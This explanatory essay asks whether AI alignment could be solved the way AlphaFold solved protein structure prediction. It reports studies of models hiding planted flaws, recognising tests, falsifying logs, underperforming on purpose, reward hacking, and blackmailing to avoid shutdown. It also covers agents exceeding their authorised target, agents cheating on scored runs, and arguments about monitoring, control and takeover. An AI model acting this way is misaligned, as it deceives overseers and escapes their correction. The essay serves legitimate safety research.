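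These records are less useful than they look, because a person or a monitoring program has to recognise misbehaviour before anyone can label it. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the systems produce. Nobody has reliable labels for the behaviour of systems whose work people cannot follow, which are the systems where alignment matters most.

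### Finding planted flaws

In AI alignment, the closest equivalent to an independent laboratory measurement is an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw and hide it, and other teams try to find the flaw without being told what it is. The first team can check their answers because it put the flaw there.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a game of this kind with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting a high score without properly doing the task. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 study, auditors who could only prompt the models and read their replies failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

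Four teams and one flaw are too few to give a useful detection rate, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test in which an AI system does the auditing. They made versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. One version flatters its users, one quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

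The group instilled each flaw in two ways, training some models on conversations that showed the flaw and others on invented documents that described it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the group trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. With 14 flaws, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the flaw. A run was a success if any guess was right.

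| Models | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| All 56 | Conversation and the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group: trained on documents, weaker training against confession | Average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group: trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | Average over all tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used another AI system to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This worked very well on the models trained on documents, probably because it resembled their training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse.

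Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less useful overall than the best ways of prompting it. Sometimes the tools found the right evidence, but the auditor didn't know how to use it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems, and a tool detected internal activity related to programming contests, but the auditor still asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

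A stronger auditor than Haiku would probably improve on these rates. A more serious problem is that planted flaws may differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw that develops during ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find. Their auditor also knew there was a flaw to find. Someone auditing a new commercial model doesn't know this, and if they find nothing, they have no answer key to check whether they missed something.

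Planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because the group trained its models not to confess, whereas many natural flaws, such as flattery, are easy to see. AuditBench is probably least informative about the case that worries researchers most, in which a capable system develops a flaw and a way of hiding it without anyone intending either. A CASP round that used only proteins the assessors had designed would have a similar weakness, because success on them might not carry over to natural proteins.

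### Blind tests and meaningful scores

Most tests of commercial AI systems are not blind, unlike CASP and auditing games. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models. A company that writes both the training data and the tests can unintentionally make them similar, much as predictors in the early 1990s fitted their methods to structures they already knew.

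OpenAI has taken some steps to prevent this. In one set of tests, half of the prompts designed to get around Astra's safety training came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI also revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model.

Outside testers have begun to publish comparisons too. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, measured how often models reward-hacked in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce this behaviour, at least in tests. Gray Swan says it funds these public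 assessments itself and controls their conclusions, though it also works with OpenAI on other safety tests.

A blind test is useful only if its score tracks the goal. For single protein chains, biologists can usually use a predicted structure with a high GDT_TS. Alignment scores track what people want less closely, as two tests of Astra illustrate.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that the model Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that another model, Astra, never did.

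The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra in simulations. When it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access, Astra took malicious actions up to 12 per cent of the time, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software.

Both results could be accurate, because the situations differed. But anyone who wants to know whether Astra stays within its authority gets a different answer from each test. Two measures of a protein model can also disagree, but an assessor can lay the model over the experimental structure and see why.

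Even a consistent score may cover too little of a model's behavior. According to Business Standard, an Anthropic paper from November 2026 argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model can respond well at first, then give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context.

### Systems that recognise a test

A protein has the same shape whether or not it is a CASP target, but an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

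In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported how this awareness developed in an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of such tests at first and in 20.6 per cent later, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests. Its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test during tests of ordinary ability, so the increase did not come from mentioning them in every kind of test.

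Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it, beyond what the task describes. Metagaming increased during the same training in tests of both alignment and ability, even when the total length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

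Safety training later had mixed effects. The table compares the model late in its training for ability with the version that OpenAI released.

| Alignment test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

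Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Awareness of being watched doesn't always improve behaviour. During the earlier training, metagaming increased while misaligned actions stayed common or became more common in many of the tests.

Newer models are generally better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The group summarised each model's performance as

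AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ × P(s_test = s_real),

where s_test is the score of a randomly chosen test transcript, s_real is the score of a randomly chosen real one, and P is a probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

These figures describe what a model can recognise when asked, and it may not consider the question in ordinary use. The real transcripts came from public sources, so they may not represent the conversations any one company handles. The figures could also understate a model's ability if it hid that ability by answering dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test for.

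Counting how often models mention a test is an unreliable alternative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model, they found internal activity that separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model suspected a test. The internal activity was only weakly correlated, always below 0.19, with whether an answer showed such a sign.

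Some of that internal signal may reflect the subject or style of the questions, because real conversations differ from test questions in many ways. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially shifted the activity towards the "test" side, most of the models they tried were more likely to mention being tested. The signal therefore seems to be somewhat connected to awareness of being tested, even if it is a poor guide to any single answer.

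Evaluation awareness has already made some test results almost impossible to interpret. Apollo saw little misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but the model mentioned being tested much more often than Sol had. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, an online publication about AI. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

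Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the distortion can be limited. The company found that one set of training data made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed that data. Leike reports that the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, and he thinks evaluation awareness accounts for little of the improvement his team saw in 2025. He doesn't claim to know whether this is true of other companies' models.

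Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 to estimate how the model might behave if it did not suspect a test. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. This is useful evidence, but the method requires access to a model's internals and had less effect on awareness that the model did not put into words.

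### Can developers correct their mistakes?

DeepMind could fail without harming anyone while it was developing AlphaFold 2. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis recalls that for six months to a year the early versions were much worse than AlphaFold 1. The team lost time and computing power but kept changing the design until the accuracy improved.

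Many failures of AI alignment have also been fairly easy to correct. Leike reports that simple changes to the training data stopped Anthropic's models from taking certain harmful actions on their own initiative, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the models almost never took such actions in the company's tests.

The Hugging Face incident was more serious because it affected another company. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. OpenAI has since trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Developers can evidently learn from such failures, although some of the harm may fall on outsiders.

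Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can study failures and try again only while AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity. Once a system is capable enough to do so, they argue, the methods for aligning it have to work on the first attempt, because if they failed, nobody would survive to try again.

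According to this argument, testing weaker systems can't fully settle whether those methods will work on a more capable one, because it will have options the weaker ones lacked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't go and repair if something fails in space.

Structure prediction required less generalization to unfamiliar cases than AI alignment does. Natural proteins follow the same physics and share a limited number of folds, so even a CASP target without a template had much in common with the proteins in AlphaFold's training data. Programs were less accurate on less familiar problems, such as RNA and new kinds of small molecule, but laboratories could discover these failures safely by measuring the structures. For AI alignment, the most important unfamiliar case is a more capable system in situations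 that no earlier system has faced, where a failure may be far more dangerous.

A common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI systems will not suddenly cross from one situation into the other. Leike expects a fairly continuous series of improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way. Bad tendencies should then appear first in systems too weak to do much damage, as deception, blackmail and cheating on tests already have. He also argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they can first build a trustworthy AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are.

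The record supports this reply for failures that people can see. It is less reassuring about failures that a system conceals, and a system that recognises tests can conceal them more easily. Companies also correct the misbehaviour they detect, so what remains will tend to be the kind their tests miss. Both sides would therefore expect the rate of misbehaviour in tests to fall, at least for a while.

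The speed of progress also matters, because larger jumps in capability would give developers fewer chances to see a problem in a mild form. An essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 predicts that the jumps over the next few years will be at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing that there would be no second chance than that the first attempt would be likely to fail. Some space probes have worked the first time because engineers understood and tested their parts well. The argument also depends on a misaligned system being able to defeat every safeguard at once, including other AI systems. A gradual transition might give people time to prevent this. But the argument identifies a real difference from AlphaFold, whose developers never had to get anything right on the first attempt.

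### Solving alignment in parts

Researchers could measure progress on structure prediction, and largely solve it, without explaining how proteins fold. Leike thinks much of AI alignment can be made measurable in a similar way, which is the strongest reason to expect methods like AlphaFold's to help.

Automated auditing measures the behaviour of current products. Control is the problem of preventing damage even if an AI system is misaligned, and researchers can measure it by having an automated attacker try to get past their safeguards. For work on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, Leike points to a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

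PGR = (M − W) / (S − W).

Here W is the score of a weak supervisor on some task, S is the score of a stronger model trained on the correct answers, and M is the stronger model's score when trained only on the weak supervisor's answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the model trained on correct answers gets 90 per cent, and the model trained on the supervisor's answers gets 81 per cent. The PGR is then (81 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.7, so the weak supervision recovered 70 per cent of the gap.

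This is a clear objective, and researchers can run many of these experiments at low cost. But they need the correct answers to calculate S and M, so they have to use tasks that somebody can already check and hope the results carry over to tasks that nobody can. Leike says the hard problem is aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand, and that it is still unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on difficult tasks that lack clear standards for success, but made little progress.

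Solving the measurable parts of alignment would still make current systems safer, and it might produce tools for the harder problem, as contact prediction did for structure prediction. But it would not guarantee success on the whole problem, because a system could do well on auditing, control and supervision and still behave differently once it no longer expected anyone to be watching.

Researchers who agree that current models have improved draw different conclusions about the future. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most of them pretty well aligned, but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026),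 Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

These views are compatible, because a low risk from today's systems does not imply a low risk from much more capable ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. This is a personal estimate that no blind test can check in advance.

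### The conditions compared

| Condition | Structure prediction | AI alignment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vast search space | Yes | Yes |
| Clear objective | Yes, the distance from measured positions | Only for some parts of the problem |
| Ample data or a good simulator | Yes, for single protein chains | Yes for current systems, but not for systems whose work people cannot follow |
| Independent ground truth | Laboratory measurements | Only for planted flaws and tasks that people can check |
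| Blind test | CASP | Auditing games and some outside tests, but companies do much of the testing themselves |
| Score that tracks the goal | Closely, for single chains | Loosely, and different tests can give conflicting results for the same model |
| Subject that does not react to testing | Yes | No, and newer models are better at recognising tests |
| Cheap, correctable errors | Yes | Often so far, but perhaps not for much more capable systems |
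| Test cases that resemble the important ones | Yes, for most single chains | Not for more capable systems in new situations |

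## Could AI systems solve alignment as AlphaFold solved structures?

Machine learning could play a narrow or a broad role in solving AI alignment. AlphaFold's role in structure prediction was narrow. People chose the problem, collected the data, designed the network and decided what counted as success, and the trained network only turned sequences into coordinates. In the broad role, AI systems would also do much of the researchers' work. An AI agent, a language model that can search the web, write code and run experiments over many steps, would read the literature, propose a method, test it and write up the results.

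Most proposals for AI alignment rely on agents of this kind, because nobody has the data to train an equivalent of AlphaFold. Training one would take thousands of AI systems, each reliably labelled "aligned" or "misaligned", and researchers have reliable labels only for planted flaws and for behaviour that people can check. An agent, like a human researcher, can start work without such data. But somebody still has to judge whether its results are right, and most of the dispute over automated alignment research is about how hard that is.

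### The Superalignment programme

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, proposed a "minimal viable product for alignment", an AI system just good enough at alignment research to help find the remaining solutions. He thought the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, according to *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of his statements.

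OpenAI took up the idea on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead the team, and OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The team would first build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher. As *AISN 14* explains, that system could align a somewhat more capable one, which could align the next.

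A human-level automated researcher would be enough to start with because a company can run many copies of it at once. In an interview quoted in *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, Leike hoped for systems that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". OpenAI planned to check the researcher by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it in the system's internal activity. OpenAI also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary from the time, welcomes the money and attention but doubts that the plan makes the hard parts of the problem any easier.

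The programme lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. He was objecting to the company's priorities, not a scientific result, so the team's end is little evidence about whether the plan could have worked. He joined Anthropic two weeks later and is still working on the same goal there.

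### Agents that fix measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which came out in August 2026, is perhaps the most direct test of the idea so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The problems included deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training.

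Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. Before any training, a monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger AI system. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the score where all five agents could use it.

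Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and his co-authors calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven results. If a method closed 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 0.5 and the geometric mean (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.36. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

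The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. The treated models also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never knew about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit of the kind described earlier, the treated models did better in almost every comparison. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered a great deal.

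Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one problem. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150 an hour.

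This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the people could not test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, which is not surprising for first attempts that nobody had debugged. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and his co-authors don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

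The agents mostly chose and adjusted existing methods. For flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals were to train the model on its own better answers, following a published approach. The agents occasionally cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

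Anthropic announced the work as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's own title is more accurate because it leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and his co-authors tested only failures that could already be measured, and they did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

The agents can't work on a failure that the tests miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an intermediate version of an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had found no severe misalignment in it. Agents that optimised for those evaluations could have scored very well without fixing the problem.

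### Agents on open-ended questions

The same model did much worse when nobody supplied a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has been given data unlike its training examples. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

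They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. They had also started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested the most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and dropped them after a poor result. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no useful signal existed.

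The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

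Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model or its software. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

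*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studies agents that create new benchmarks and finds that people still play a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with Chen and his co-authors' finding that starting the agents from human ideas made no difference, because people had already built the benchmarks in their experiment. The agents in the newer study were also poor at locating where another agent had cheated.

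Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects this split to persist. Agents should soon be good at empirical research, which means running experiments towards a goal somebody has set. Conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work. In structure prediction, people had done that work long before DeepMind arrived, by founding CASP and agreeing on GDT_TS.

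### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Leike thinks people can supply the missing signal. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research. If he is right, people could get useful work from agents that are better researchers than they are by rejecting bad results and rewarding good ones.

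The principle clearly holds for some tasks. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from their product can be practically impossible. The principle doesn't hold for every task. In the discussion at one of Leike's talks, published as *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone pointed out that it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours. Leike replied that the question is whether the principle holds for the tasks people care about, and he claimed that it does for academic research.

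The simplified folding problem described earlier, in which a chain of two kinds of amino acid runs along a grid, suggests why the answer might vary within one field. Anyone can check that a proposed fold has 30 contacts, but confirming that no other fold has more means ruling out all the alternatives, and there is no known quick way to do that for every sequence. Claims about AI systems differ in a similar way. One transcript can prove that a model will deceive a user, but no number of clean transcripts can prove that it never will. A developer needs the second kind of claim before trusting a very capable system.

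John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks people would fail to judge an AI system's alignment research correctly. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be in the same position. They may ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer, or train the system to produce work that merely looks expert, because they can't tell the difference. He thinks the worst part is that they would not notice. Developers usually improve a product by finding and fixing problems, which they can't do if nothing seems wrong.

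*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* gives the example of the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how suddenly AI will change the world. Informed readers could follow both sides and still not know who was right. An AI system's arguments about alignment might leave them equally unsure.

One reader of Wentworth's essay replies that his argument proves too much. Understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and if that were mostly false, even a person who solved AI alignment could not convince anyone. People also hire lawyers and engineers to do work they could not do themselves. This is a fair answer to the strongest version of Wentworth's claim. But clients of lawyers and engineers benefit from courts, building inspections and a long record of whose work proved sound, and alignment research on very capable systems has no such record yet.

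The history of structure prediction supports Wentworth more than Leike. Before CASP, specialists could not tell from the published papers which methods would fail on new proteins. In 2020, almost all the programs for judging predicted structures failed to pick out AlphaFold's far better structures of coronavirus proteins. Checking a prediction was surprisingly hard until the experimental answer arrived and made it easy. So Leike's principle seems to depend on what information the judge has.

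Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar argument about alignment research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They assume for the sake of argument that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Some research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards. But human judgement is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large commercial one. Training an agent on human approval for those tasks removes only the mistakes that people notice.

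Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and his colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Human researchers make errors too, and scientists usually correct them when somebody builds on a false result and the work fails. But it isn't safe to wait for such a failure when the false result is that a very capable system is aligned.

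Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He would start with the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, have AI agents do an enormous amount of it, and use the results to make the rest safer to automate. He also points out that companies face some of the same difficulties in automating other sciences, so they have commercial reasons to overcome them. He admits that the solutions could come too late and that mistakes in those other fields may matter less. A reader's comment on the essay adds that research on making AI more capable always has a fallback measure, such as revenue, but alignment research has none.

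### Trusting an answer nobody can explain

Biologists use AlphaFold's predicted structures although nobody can say exactly how the network arrives at them. Laboratories can check the predictions by measuring some of the structures, and these checks have shown that AlphaFold's confidence scores are accurate on average. A biologist can therefore use a high-scoring prediction and order an experiment when the score is low.

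People could come to trust some alignment results in the same way. If an agent finds a training method that reduces flattery, developers can test the trained model on fresh conversations and keep the method if it works, whether or not they know why. Formal proofs are another possibility, because a computer can check one that no person could follow. People would still have to do the conceptual work of deciding whether the theorem describes what they mean by an aligned system.

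A full explanation isn't always necessary. CASP's organisers once assumed that atomic accuracy would require better physics, but AlphaFold 2 achieved it without that. They could find out that they were wrong because each prediction could be checked against a structure that somebody was measuring. Developers, however, have to decide whether to believe that a more capable system will behave well in untried situations before anyone has measured its behaviour there. They therefore need an argument, and Bowkis and his colleagues warn that it may rest on concepts that people can't follow.

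The closest equivalent of a confidence score would be what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. To be useful it would have to be calibrated, so that systems with an estimated risk of 1 per cent turned out to be misaligned about 1 per cent of the time. Jumper and his co-authors could check AlphaFold's calibration on more than 10,000 newly measured protein chains. The number of AI systems needed to check a claimed risk p, with 95 per cent confidence and no failures, is

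n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

which is about 300 systems for a risk of 1 per cent. Developers release a few major models a year. Those models are not independent of each other, and a system that hid its goals well would wrongly count as a success.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose developers initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is aligned. If the papers are independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a probability of about 0.02 per cent. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1:8, or about 11 per cent. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share an assumption, and a reviewer may not know about it.

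Asking the agents how sure they are does not currently help much. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites a study in which language models tended to overrate the safety and correctness of their own actions. Reinforcement learning may contribute to this, since a model can lose reward for pointing out faults in its own work.

Researchers could still build something closer to CASP for alignment research. Bowkis and his colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that answers exist but the agents haven't seen them. They also suggest using tasks that only experts can mark, to test whether a method of supervision helps non-experts reach the right verdict. Experiments by Kirgis and his colleagues already work somewhat like this, though their ground truth was an expert's opinion rather than a set of coordinates.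 A good record on such tests would be real evidence that an agent's judgement can be trusted on problems people have solved, but weaker evidence that it can be trusted on unsolved ones.

### Which has to come first?

AlphaFold could not harm its users beyond, say, wasting a month of a biologist's time with a wrong structure. It had no goals that conflicted with theirs, and DeepMind did not have to solve any part of structure prediction to make it safe to run. An AI system able to solve alignment would be a capable agent with access to the code and data that shape its successors. If it were misaligned, it could hide flaws in its research or pass its own goals on to those successors. So it seems that developers would need to solve alignment before they could safely use such a system to solve it.

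The usual reply is that the first automated researcher can be much weaker than the systems it later helps to align. Leike has said that he doesn't know how to align a vastly smarter system, but that people may not need to. In his view, they need to align the next generation, which is an easier problem, and then let it help align the one after. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith adopts a version of this milestone. He also thinks automation may be necessary, because human researchers are slow and few and the problem may need a lot of work in a short time.

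Chen and his co-authors tried a small version of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

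This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the gap between the two models was small, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was optimising against, so the score doesn't measure how the model would have behaved elsewhere.

Errors can also accumulate over a long series of such steps. Suppose each generation's safety assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Later systems might catch an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds. But if one generation is misaligned and nobody notices, it helps assess the next one.

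Developers don't have to trust an automated researcher completely, because they can restrict its access, monitor it and have other systems check its work. These precautions suit systems whose tricks people can still recognise, as they mostly can with today's agents. In Chen and his co-authors' experiment, the agents' attempts to cheat were often plain in their written reasoning. But today's agents are not yet good enough at the open-ended part of research to solve alignment. The plan needs a period in which agents are good enough for that part and still weak enough to check.

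How long such a period would last depends partly on which skills improve first. Developers train agents heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this may make them better at capabilities research than at alignment research. The agents could then help build more powerful successors before they are able to align them.

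## What does the case say about how long alignment will take?

The protein case can't be used to predict when AI alignment will be solved. It is a counterexample to one common argument for pessimism, that a problem nobody has solved in decades must be unsolvable. It is also a good test of simple forecasting rules, most of which would have done badly in 2018.

### Who has made the comparison?

Nobody seems to have argued at length that AI alignment will be solved the way structure prediction was. Yudkowsky uses AlphaFold 2 to argue about how capable AI systems may become and how abruptly, which, if he is right, makes alignment more urgent rather than easier.

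*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, the critical reply described earlier, suggests a limit to any such comparison. It treats the folding of natural proteins as a promise problem, where the solver may assume that every input has some special property. Alignment researchers have no guarantee that the AI systems that most need aligning will resemble the ones already studied.

Others expect a breakthrough in AI alignment for different reasons. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woods and Ace suggest that one of the field's new researchers might be only a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter objects that progress in a field doesn't closely follow the number of people in it. CASP's record fits both views, since many groups competed in 2020 but one made nearly all of that round's advance.

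While CASP scores were flat, the archives of protein structures and sequences were growing. This growth didn't show in the scores until deep networks could use the data, and then the scores rose quickly. AI alignment is also accumulating materials for a solution, including models with planted flaws, automated audits, tools for examining a network's internal activity, and agents that run experiments cheaply. The lack of a solution today may therefore be a poor guide to the next five years.

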